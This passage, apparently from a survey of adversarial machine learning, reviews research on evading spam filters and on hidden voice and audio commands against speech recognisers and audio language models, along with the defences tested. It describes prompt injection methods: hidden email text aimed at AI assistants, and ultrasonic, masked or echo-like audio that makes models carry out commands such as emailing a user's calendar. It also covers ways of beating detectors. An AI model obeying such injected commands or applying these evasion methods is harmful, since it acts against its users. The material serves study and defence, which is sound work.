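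A spammer who could only guess which words to use would need luck to reach the low end of the ranges. News articles gave the best word list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, while discussion-group postings did the opposite. Querying the filter removed this uncertainty, but finding the first good words took about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, and finding the best ones took more than 60,000. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be a reasonable number for someone with ten million to send. Even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

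Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to defeat by querying because it relied heavily on a few words. The strongest of these words provided 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail in these tests, partly because some users had mislabelled their messages. Lowd and Meek briefly tried limiting this rate to 5% and found the filters more vulnerable.

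### A filter that anticipates the spammer

A year earlier, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which both players weigh gains and losses. The filter earned 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 for each spam message it delivered. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked, because losing a real message can do far more harm than receiving an advertisement. If c is that penalty, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + c) / 2.

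A higher penalty protects legitimate mail but makes the spammer's task easier. With the advertisement from the earlier example, which starts at 6, the spammer would need this many business words:

| Penalty for blocking legitimate mail | Log-odds needed to block | Words needed to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 | 7 |
| 100 | 3.92 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6.22 | 0 |

In the simplest version of the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message delivered and loses 1 point for each word added. The spammer finds the fewest words that bring the message's spam score below the threshold, and sends the altered message only if that takes fewer than 20 words. If each good word subtracted only 0.2 from the score instead of 0.7, crossing a threshold of zero would take more than 30 words, so the spammer would not send the message.

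The filter then takes this strategy into account. For an incoming message x′, it replaces the usual probability of seeing that message as spam with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every message x that the spammer would send as x′.

This sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A spammer who tries to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message gets through, so disguised spam clusters just below the filter's threshold. The new formula raises the estimated probability that a message there is spam if removing one of its good words would push it back over the threshold.

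Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on messages from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The filter that anticipated the attack missed only 93. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the anticipating filter missed 164 and naive Bayes missed 408. The anticipating filter blocked no more legitimate messages than naive Bayes did in any of these tests.

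These results depend on the filter predicting the spammer's behaviour correctly. They assume that both players know each other's costs and that the spammer believes the filter is still ordinary naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. A small departure from the predicted behaviour could matter a lot. For example, the message with ten business words has one more than it needs, since nine would bring the total to −0.3. A cost-minimising spammer would never send it, so under the formula it would not count as a disguised version of the original advertisement.

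### Misspelled words

Spammers can get past a word-based filter by deliberately misspelling words. The filter treats each new spelling as a new word, for which it has no training data, and spammers can produce new spellings faster than it can learn them. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley found hundreds of spellings of "Viagra" in a single public collection of email from 2005 (*Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*).

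Their filter, which they entered in a 2006 competition, compares overlapping fragments of text instead of whole words. The three-letter fragments of "cheap" are "che", "hea" and "eap". If a spammer writes "che-ap", the fragment "che" is still there. The filter also stores a copy of every fragment with its second character removed. This turns the four-character fragment "e-ap" into "eap", which matches a fragment of the original word. The same step handles substitutions such as "ch3ap", because "h3a" and the correctly spelled "hea" both become "ha".

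The competition scored filters by how often they ranked a random legitimate message as more suspicious than a random spam message. On public English email, Sculley and colleagues' filters made this mistake 0.04% to 0.06% of the time, compared with a median of 0.3% for all entries. On one private collection, they did no better than the median. These scores cover all the mail in each collection, so they don't show how much of the success came from recognising misspelled words.

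### Look-alike letters and hidden text

A spammer can also replace letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on screen but have different codes, so a word containing the Cyrillic letter is new to the filter. Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020), in *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, tested this on 5,172 emails, 1,500 of them spam. They trained four types of filter on normal text and replaced seven letters throughout the test messages. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50%. When they made the same replacements in the training messages, accuracy returned to nearly 100%.

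This experiment is weaker evidence for spam evasion than it appears. Sokolov and colleagues altered the legitimate test messages too, and most of the errors were legitimate messages classified as spam, whereas a spammer needs spam to be classified as legitimate. The replacements probably removed so many familiar words that the filters gave their default answer, which here was "spam". The researchers also tested a working email service, but with only one altered scam message, which reached the inbox although the original had not.

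Normalisation counters this trick before classification. The software identifies the message's language and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with that language's own. The filter then receives familiar words, and it can also treat the mixture of alphabets as evidence of spam. However, some people have good reasons to mix alphabets, such as when writing about Russian names in English.

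Hidden text lets spammers show the filter and the reader different messages. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes how spammers manipulated HTML, the code that formats an email, to conceal suspicious words from filters. Hidden text has a new use when the reader is a program. Arntz (2026) warns in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* of phishing messages aimed at the recipient's AI assistant. An assistant that processes a message's code may take in text that its owner never sees. A filter that classifies only the visible text would protect the owner from hidden padding but might leave the assistant exposed, so a filter meant to protect them both needs to check both the visible and hidden text.

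### Words inside pictures

Spammers also moved their text into images, where a text filter could not read it. Mail providers responded with software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers added faint background clutter to make the extraction less accurate. Later filters classified the image directly, without extracting the text.

Phung and Stamp (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, attacked filters of this later type. They used one dataset of 928 spam and 830 ordinary images, and a harder one of 810 spam and 784 ordinary images, in which the spam had ordinary pictures blended into it. On each dataset they trained a simple dense network and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image. They computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every spam image. In a second attack, they blended features of ordinary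 images into the spam before adding the perturbation. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack.

| Network and dataset | Universal perturbation | With blended features |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, original dataset | 98.7% | 72.2% |
| Convolutional, original dataset | 49.9% | 50.4% |
| Dense, harder dataset | 94.3% | 78.7% |
| Convolutional, harder dataset | 8.4% | 23.7% |

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the network. The universal perturbation hardly affected the dense networks, but the convolutional network did no better than chance on the original dataset. Phung and Stamp say their networks' normal accuracy was within about 7% of an earlier study's results, which were 99% on real image spam and 68% on the harder dataset. The convolutional network's accuracy on the original dataset therefore fell by more than 40 percentage points. The 8.4% figure is the most striking, but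 that network may have started from a much lower accuracy.

The attacks were black-box only in a limited sense, because Phung and Stamp computed the perturbations on enlarged versions of the target networks, trained on the same data. A spammer would seldom have such close copies.

This work also returns to perturbing finished spam images and treats smaller changes as better, although a real spammer can freely change the layout, colours, lettering and background. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real spam image made from scratch in this way. Phung and Stamp knew of no spammer who had used adversarial perturbations, but they expected it to happen.

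### Spam written by language models

Language models let spammers produce new wording with almost no effort. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. University researchers working with Barracuda, an email security company, ran software that detects AI-written text on several years of messages. They estimated how often it wrongly flagged human writing by using messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That check is sensible, though human writing may have changed since then.

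The study used messages that Barracuda had already caught, so its estimate doesn't show that AI-written spam gets past filters more often. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to correct spelling and grammar and had not changed their strategies. Better grammar removes one clue, but a message that asks for the same payment through the same kind of link still resembles earlier spam.

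Experiments on phishing have mostly measured whether people click. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), fully automated messages tailored to each recipient had a 54% click rate, the same as messages by human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, with 7,700 participants, found that personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones. Generic messages did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details. Click rates don't measure whether messages get past filters, but personalised ones could also be harder to filter, since no two recipients get the same text.

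Criminals can also automate the kind of querying that Lowd and Meek studied. In 2025, TechRadar described SpamGPT, a kit that sends test messages and checks whether they reach the inbox or the spam folder. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a newer kit that also rewrites blocked messages automatically. These reports show that such tools exist, but not how often they succeed. Still, they weaken the argument that attackers get too little feedback to adapt, at least for email, where a spammer can open an account with the provider and check the inbox.

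Mail providers publish little that would answer this question. Google has sued a suspected cybercrime group that it accuses of using its Gemini model to help build spam messages, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to Ramírez's *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (2026), which is based on an interview with Google's head of trust and safety. That figure excludes the attempts that Gmail missed. If Gmail caught 99.9% of all attempts, about 100,000 a day would still get through.

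Language models can also work as filters. The 2026 spear-phishing paper tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 381 emails. The model classified 97.25% of them correctly and labeled no legitimate message as phishing. That is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to show that the filter would block legitimate mail rarely enough for a mail provider. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.8% of legitimate mail would have had about a 5% chance of blocking none of them. Such a filter would block nearly one message a day for someone who receives 100 legitimate ones.

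### The first message and the ones that follow

Tom Fawcett, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, argued that real spam filtering differs from the static classification problem that most researchers study. Some errors do more harm than others, the mail keeps changing, and spammers and filters repeatedly respond to each other. The defender has to limit the damage before the filter adapts, but doesn't have to anticipate every possible message. Most defences do little against the first message of a new kind.

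| Defence | First message of a new kind | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalisation | Helps if existing rules cover the disguise | Helps until spammers find another disguise |
| Sender reputation | Helps if the sender already has a bad record | Helps until the spammer changes accounts |
| User reports | No help | Help once enough people have reported similar messages |
| Retraining | No help | Helps against messages like those in the new training data |
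| Lower blocking threshold | May block it, along with more legitimate mail | Same effect |

Sender reputation is the only one of these that doesn't depend on the message's content, so new wording doesn't weaken it. Ramírez reports that Google extends the idea by looking for signals from the same attacker across its products. Reputation is weak against senders with no history and hijacked accounts with a good one. Blocking all new senders would stop much of this spam, but it would also block the first message from a new customer or a long-lost friend.

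User reports take time to accumulate. Suppose a spammer sends 100,000 copies an hour, one recipient in 1,000 reports the message, and the provider starts retraining after 50 reports. The 50th report arrives after half an hour, when the spammer has sent 50,000 copies. If retraining takes another hour, a total of 150,000 copies get through. Cutting retraining to six minutes reduces the total to 60,000.

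Now suppose a language model writes 100 versions of a spam message and the filter can't tell that they belong together. Each version goes out only 1,000 times an hour, so it takes 50 hours to collect 50 reports. Five million messages would get through before the provider started retraining. Providers therefore need to group messages by features that are harder to vary than wording, such as the site a link leads to.

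Retraining worked well in Lowd and Meek's tests. When they padded spam with words found by querying, the original filters blocked 63% to almost 100% less of it. After retraining on 5,000 newer messages, including padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the test used the same word lists as the retraining, so it shows that filters can recover from an attack they were retrained on. Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that filters would learn faster than spammers could find new words.

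Retraining is less effective when labels arrive late. In Sculley and colleagues' tests on public English email, delayed feedback raised the share of message pairs that two of the filters ranked wrongly from 0.06% to about 0.2%. Retraining can also harm legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which spam padded with common words made the filter more likely to classify messages as spam. One proposed remedy is to ignore common words, which protects legitimate mail but discards some useful evidence.

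Repeated retraining may not lead to a stable result either. When Dalvi and colleagues had the spammer and the filter respond to each other for many rounds, the filter's average score kept alternating between two values. Once spammers had used the best good words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers switched to other words, so the old ones disappeared from spam and became signs of legitimate mail again. The spammers then went back to them. Keeping some older spam in the training data might break this cycle, but the filter would then adapt more slowly when the meaning of a word really changed.

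## How can sound with no perturbation limit deceive a speech system?

A voice assistant responds to any sound that its software recognises as a command, whether it comes from the owner, a television or a hacked loudspeaker. Like a spammer, someone attacking the assistant has a payload to deliver but doesn't need to keep it similar to any original. Unlike a spammer, who wants people to read the message, this attacker usually wants nobody nearby to understand it.

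### From sound to words

Sound consists of rapid changes in air pressure. In a microphone, these changes move a thin diaphragm, which produces a varying voltage. A circuit amplifies the voltage, filters out high frequencies and measures what remains at regular intervals, typically 16,000 times a second for speech. These measurements, or samples, form the digital signal.

Most speech recognisers extract features from the audio samples before trying to recognise words. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design. Software cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and a Fourier transform calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. The software then weights the frequencies roughly as human hearing does and compresses the result into a short list of features. A neural network uses these features to estimate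 which speech sounds or letters each frame contains, and a decoder searches for the most likely words.

Newer assistants add a language model that can answer questions, send messages or control devices. In their survey of such systems, *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of connecting the model to sound. Some systems transcribe the speech and give the model only the text. Others give it features from an audio encoder, and a third group converts the sound into tokens that the model processes alongside words. In the last two designs, the model can also respond to music, background noise and tone of voice.

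### What people nearby can hear

A listener's suspicion matters only if someone is close enough to hear the command and can still stop it. In an empty room, the attacker doesn't need to disguise the command and can play it in a clear synthetic voice. The same is true if the device acts before anyone can react and the owner can't undo the result, as with some payments.

If someone is listening, the attacker can use a sound that people can't hear, a sound that seems like noise, or ordinary speech or music with a command hidden in it. An inaudible sound can be very powerful as long as it stays outside the range of human hearing. Noise doesn't have to resemble any particular recording, though a loud burst may make people look for its source. Only the third choice limits how far the attacker can change a given recording, because the speech or music must still sound ordinary.

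### Hidden voice commands

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) made commands that phones recognised but people often could not understand. They extracted features from a spoken command and rebuilt a sound from the features alone. This removed much of the detail that people use to follow speech but kept most of what a recogniser needs.

They played the results to two phones running Google's speech recogniser, from about three metres away and with background noise. Online workers transcribed the same sounds. The table shows how often the phones and the workers got the meaning right.

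| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, hidden | People, normal | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The team had thought the hidden "call 911" in the last row was unintelligible, but people understood it slightly more often than the normal version. Distorted speech is much easier to understand for someone who already knows the words, so an attacker can't judge by ear whether a command is well hidden.

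A second attack used no original recording. It targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters the researchers knew. Sphinx reduced each frame of 410 samples to 13 basic features. Starting from the text of a command, the researchers worked out which speech sounds Sphinx would need to detect, then used gradients to build a waveform that would produce them. They also made each speech sound much shorter than normal, which made the command hard for people to understand, although Sphinx could still recognise it.

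Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 plays through a loudspeaker half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of these commands had the right meaning. When the researchers placed a command between two normally spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most apparently took it for noise.

This attack worked under narrow conditions. The command took 32 hours to compute, and the researchers tuned it to one loudspeaker in a quiet room. Most recognisers now use neural networks instead of the kind of statistical model that Sphinx used.

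### Different sounds with the same features

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) presents a faster method that needs no knowledge of the recognition model. It relies on the processing before the model, which can turn very different sounds into nearly the same features.

A frame with four samples, [1, 2, 3, 4], becomes [4, 3, 2, 1] when reversed. The Fourier transform compares each frame with waves of different frequencies. For each wave, it multiplies every sample by the wave's value at the same point and adds up the results.

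| Wave | Result for [1, 2, 3, 4] | Result for [4, 3, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: [1, 1, 1, 1] | 10 | 10 |
| One cycle, cosine: [1, 0, −1, 0] | −2 | 2 |
| One cycle, sine: [0, 1, 0, −1] | −2 | 2 |
| Two cycles: [1, −1, 1, −1] | −2 | 2 |

The strength, or magnitude, of the one-cycle frequency combines its cosine and sine results: √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. Both frames therefore have magnitudes of 10, 2.83 and 2. (The full transform has a fourth value, which repeats the 2.83.) The frames differ only in the signs of their results, which carry information about phase, or where each wave is in its cycle when the frame begins. Many recognisers discard the phase and keep the magnitudes, so they can't tell these two frames apart.

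Reversing many very short stretches of a spoken command keeps its speech sounds in order but adds a jump at almost every join, which people hear as noise. Reversing the whole command would put the sounds in the wrong order. In a real recogniser, the altered command's features match the original's only approximately, because the reversed stretches don't line up with the recogniser's frames.

Abdullah and colleagues used four kinds of distortion, alone or together:

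- **Time-domain inversion** reverses short stretches of the signal, as in the example.
- **Random phase generation** keeps the magnitude of each frequency but gives it a new, random phase.
- **High-frequency addition** adds loud tones above the range of speech. The recogniser filters them out, but people hear them over the command.
- **Time scaling** speeds up the command, because recognisers have to cope with fast talkers.

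The researchers tested 12 models, ten that transcribed speech and two that identified speakers. Seven of the 12 were proprietary. When the researchers sent sound files directly to the models, they found a working distorted version of every test phrase. For the proprietary models, this took fewer than ten queries. They also played distorted commands to seven of the transcription models through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from the microphone. The models transcribed 35 of 39 commands correctly, although one model needed less distorted versions.

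These figures show that the features survive the distortion. It is much less certain how well the commands were hidden, because Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test. They argued that established research on hearing explained why people would find such sounds hard to understand. On the web page with their audio samples, they warn that a command becomes understandable as soon as the listener knows the text. A listening test would have been worthwhile after the "call 911" result. The added tones can also be unpleasant or even painful, so people might investigate a noise they can't understand.

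### Sounds that exist only in the microphone

People can't hear ultrasound, but a microphone can turn it into an audible signal. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, describe the microphone's output for an incoming signal s as

output = k₁s + k₂s² + k₃s³ + …

For ordinary sounds the first term dominates, and the output is a faithful copy. With strong ultrasound, the squared term also matters. If the signal contains two tones, at 30,000 and 31,000 cycles per second, squaring it multiplies them together, which creates new tones at their sum, 61,000, and their difference, 1,000. The microphone's filter removes the very high frequencies but keeps the tone at 1,000, which is well within the range of speech. If the strength of an ultrasonic tone follows the waveform of a spoken command, the squared term recreates the command in the same way.

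The recogniser then correctly transcribes a command that was never audible in the room. This is a failure of the sensor, so training the recogniser on more examples would not fix it.

Early ultrasound attacks needed special equipment close to the target. A later attack, NUIT, used frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce. Ling and colleagues note that these attacks can be unreliable in practice because air strongly absorbs such frequencies and small changes in position or angle alter the signal.

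Light can have a similar effect. A laser beam whose brightness follows the waveform of a command can make a small microphone produce the same kind of voltage as the spoken command would. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone but makes no sound. Wang and colleagues cover light in their survey, along with vibrations sent through solid surfaces.

### Commands hidden in music

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs so that Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed commands from them. They used gradients to bring the recogniser's internal output for the song closer to its output for the command, while changing the song as little as possible. For playback through loudspeakers, they included simulated noise in the calculation.

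The researchers hid commands in more than 200 songs. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when Kaldi received the files directly and 96% over the air. None of more than 200 people in an online study identified a command. A song can also reach many devices at once through radio or a video site. But the music still has to sound right with the command inside it, a constraint Carlini's second attack did not have.

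Psychoacoustic hiding puts the changes where people are least likely to hear them. A loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in pitch or time inaudible. The attack uses a model of human hearing to calculate the level below which a change is inaudible at each frequency and moment, and keeps its changes below that level. Louder passages allow larger changes, whereas an l_infinity limit is the same throughout the recording.

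A filter that removes whatever people can't hear will also remove changes hidden this way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) left this method out of their comparison in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* because earlier work had shown that simple filtering defeats it.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found in 2020 that attacks computed with gradients almost never transferred from one speech recogniser to another, even between two copies of a recogniser trained separately with the same data, design and initial random seeds. Distortions such as time-domain inversion avoid this problem because they target processing that many recognisers share.

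Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, got better transfer by reversing the usual order. They first created a sound that their own recogniser transcribed as the command, then searched for music to mask it. On commercial speech services from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu, the unmasked sounds succeeded 81.57% of the time and the masked ones 69.27%. Most volunteers could not make out the command in the masked versions. Xu and colleagues argue that the added sound can be any size as long as people can't understand it. They also explain that hiding a command conflicts with transfer, because a sound that works on many recognisers has to keep the essential features of the spoken command, which people can hear too.

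### Language models that take audio

These attacks date from 2022 or earlier, apart from the refinements to ultrasound, and most of the recognisers they targeted are obsolete. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten attacks, some of them old, on 11 models that accept audio, including Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025. They mixed each malicious command with a user's spoken request. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the malicious command in a simulated environment. Another language model helped judge this. The table shows seven of the attacks.

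| Attack | What people nearby hear | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Nothing | 82% |
| Pulsed sound | Short bursts of noise | 76% |
| Foreign language | Speech they may not understand | 72% |
| Noise texture | Background noise | 49% |
| Faster or slower speech | Speech that is hard to follow | 42% |
| Inverted frequencies | Twisted, noise-like sound | 8% |
| Whisper | Faint speech | 6% |

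Several of the old ideas still work, but others mostly fail. The ultrasound figure may be unreliable because these tests used sound files, which bypass the microphone that the attack depends on.

More capable models were not safer. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27%, but it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of its apparent resistance probably came from not understanding the commands.

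The attacks also reduced the share of users' requests that the models completed, from 76% to 25% on average. Someone who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may notice that something is wrong, even if the malicious command was inaudible.

Plain speech can also mislead these models. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added synthetic speech to recordings to describe events that were not in them, and asked misleading questions about absent sounds. They report success rates of 95% against Audio Flamingo 3 and 80% against Gemini 3 Pro. A person would hear the added speech but would probably not mistake a description of a barking dog for a bark.

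### Attacks that stay close to a recording

Some recent attacks do have to limit their changes. Chen and colleagues considered a user who asks a model to summarise a meeting or identify a song, not knowing that someone has altered the recording. The alteration makes the model ignore the request and do something else, such as send an email. Across 13 open models, average success rates for different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%, even though the attacker did not know what the user would ask.

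Chen and colleagues' method makes the changes resemble the natural echo of a room. In altered speech, the distortion apart from this echo had about 1/800 of the recording's power, compared with about a tenth for a standard attack under an l_infinity limit. This comparison favors the echo method because they measured its distortion against a version of the recording that already had an echo. They tested no listeners, so they based their claim that the changes are imperceptible on computed measures of sound quality.

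The attack transferred best between closely related models. Recordings made with open models succeeded between 52% and 98% of the time against related models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral, depending on the type of misbehaviour. Against another Mistral model, which had the same audio encoder but a different language model, success ranged from 14% to 65%. All of these tests sent audio files directly to the services.

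Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) come closest to a standard norm-bounded attack in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. They used the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio, but not its language model, to compute one small perturbation that works on many recordings and speakers. Small perturbations therefore remain dangerous, but mainly for people who give a model recordings from someone else, because an attacker who can play sounds into a room doesn't need to keep the perturbation small.

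### Tests through loudspeakers

Playing a sound in a room and recording it adds echo, background noise and distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested whether an attack on speech recognition survives this. It altered the features of 100 spoken phrases, turned them back into sound, played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of those spoken) was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way. The attack disrupted the transcripts, but the test didn't show that an attacker could insert a chosen command, and it used only one indoor setting at a fixed volume.

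*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports a less conclusive test. Noise played from a laptop and recorded on an iPhone changed Qwen2-Audio's output. But much of the paper's evidence is how improbable the resulting text was, which is only weak evidence of whether an assistant would obey a particular command.

Liu and colleagues tested attacks from different angles and distances. From half a metre away, average success across their attacks fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was turned 90 degrees. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 trials on three models at distances of two to five metres. They failed on one model at three metres but worked on it at four and five, so single trials like these can't establish a reliable range.

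They also tested a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. Noise-like commands were more noticeable. Volunteers often heard commands in a dialect or foreign language but did not understand them. This disguise fails if someone present speaks the language.

This is good evidence that ultrasound still works on at least one recent phone. The number of other vulnerable devices is unknown. Wang and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that physical evidence on audio attacks was still limited and hard to compare.

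### Filters and microphones

Removing frequencies that speech doesn't need is a sensible defence, but a digital filter can only remove ultrasound that reaches it unchanged, not a command that the microphone has already converted to speech frequencies. Preventing that conversion requires a microphone that responds less to ultrasound. Yuan and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. Replacing microphones in existing devices is expensive, though, and a microphone that blocks ultrasound may still respond to light.

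A cover could block a laser's direct path to the microphone. A device with several microphones could also compare their signals, since sound reaches all of them but a narrow beam may hit only one.

Filtering doesn't help against high-frequency addition either. That attack relies on the filter to remove the tones that hide the command from people.

Carlini and colleagues tried making the sound slightly worse, on the theory that hidden commands are already close to unrecognisable. Their filter deleted samples at random:

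| Samples kept | Hidden commands recognised | Loss of accuracy on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.7% | None |
| 92% | 26.6% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 80% | 7.5% | 14.4 percentage points |

The milder setting causes users little trouble but still lets through more than a quarter of the hidden commands. The stronger one would annoy anyone who relies on voice control. An attacker could also design commands to survive the filter, though this is harder without knowing which samples it will delete. Carlini and colleagues did not test such an attack.

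### Is it a live voice, and whose?

Many recognisers first check whether a sound contains speech. Abdullah and colleagues tried 36 of their distorted commands on a standard speech detector, and all of them passed as speech.

A stricter check is meant to distinguish a live voice from a loudspeaker. One proposed method detects very low frequencies, between 20 and 60 cycles per second, which loudspeakers produce but most human voices do not. Abdullah and colleagues thought such checks could work against their attack but would raise some false alarms. They did not test them.

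Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish hidden commands from normal speech. It caught 99.8% of hidden commands made the same way as its training examples, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. It caught only 69.3% of the hidden commands built from scratch for Sphinx, even though nobody had designed them to evade it.

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to an authorised person. It blocks an attacker who uses a stranger's voice but is weaker against one who has a recording of the owner. Abdullah and colleagues tested two speaker-identification models, and both matched distorted recordings to the original speaker, so a command can be hard to understand and still pass as the owner's voice. Verification is also awkward for devices that serve visitors or large families.

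Liu and colleagues developed a defence that needs no stored voice. It separates a recording into different voices, checks whether they belong to the same speaker, and blocks the request if a second speaker says something that could be a command. The defence reduced the success rate of ultrasound attacks from 82% to 34%, of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%, and of pulsed sound from 76% to 25%.

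False alarms depended heavily on the surroundings. The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of ordinary requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. The method also needs two different voices to compare, so it would probably miss a command played in an empty room. Liu and colleagues expect it to be less reliable against a recording or good clone of the user's own voice, but they tested neither.

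### An attacker who knows the defence

Before testing an attacker who adapts to a defence, Chen and colleagues tried several simpler defences. Showing the model examples of attacks lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own answers caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary recordings.

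A detector that examined the model's internal attention did much better. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input influences the output, and altered recordings drew attention away from the user's request. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers changed the attack to shift the model's attention less, the detector caught 69%, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The detector still helped, but it gave much less protection against an attacker who knows how it works than the original results suggested.

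### Asking the user to confirm

A device can beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker would find it almost impossible to cancel out a beep with another sound. But people get used to alerts and stop noticing them, and an alert is useless if nobody is there.

If a device asks for spoken confirmation and the answer is always "yes", the attacker can play that too. The device could instead ask the user to repeat random words that are easy for people to understand and hard for software. Carlini and colleagues tested 50 recordings from each of two audio puzzle systems that work this way. Google's speech recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of one set and more than two-thirds of the other. Speech recognition has improved since that 2016 test, so such puzzles now offer even less protection.

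A request for confirmation can interrupt an attack that doesn't anticipate it. When Chen and colleagues tried to make Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral, read a user's calendar and email the contents to someone else, it often asked for confirmation before sending. The attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% on two other models. An attacker in the room could try to answer with another hidden command, but one who had only altered a recording would have to include the answer in advance. Requiring confirmation on a screen would prevent both, because sound alone would not be enough to give it.

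## Does training against known attacks protect against new ones?

The detector that Carlini and colleagues trained on one kind of hidden voice command was much worse at catching another kind. Adversarial training can fail in the same way, because a real attacker may not use the attack the model was trained on.

### Lines and backgrounds

Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was the strongest defence under the standard rules when Gilmer and colleagues tried two other attacks on it.

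The first attack altered only the background. To keep the digit readable, it left unchanged every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two pixels of one that bright. It could change the rest by any amount. The model's accuracy fell to 0%.

The second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and repeated this until the model gave a wrong answer. It needed no gradients or other knowledge of the model, and it took a median of six attempts. A test set attack, which uses only unaltered digits, would take a median of about 43 attempts at the model's ordinary error rate of 1.6%.

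Training with a larger norm limit would not solve this, because a norm ball big enough to include the background changes would also contain pictures of other digits.

### Digits with no original

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dispensed with the original image. They trained a generator, a network that turns a label and a list of random numbers z into a picture of that label. They then used gradients to adjust z, minimising

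L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

L₀ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label. L₁ penalises moving z far from its random starting values, so that the search doesn't keep producing the same picture. L₂ falls as a separate classifier becomes more confident that the picture still shows the intended digit. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much L₁ and L₂ count relative to L₀.

These pictures have no original to take a label from, so five online workers labelled each one. A picture counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended label.

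| Target model | Norm-bounded attack | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' digit model | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained model for house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained model for the sex of a face | 20.5% | 91.1% |
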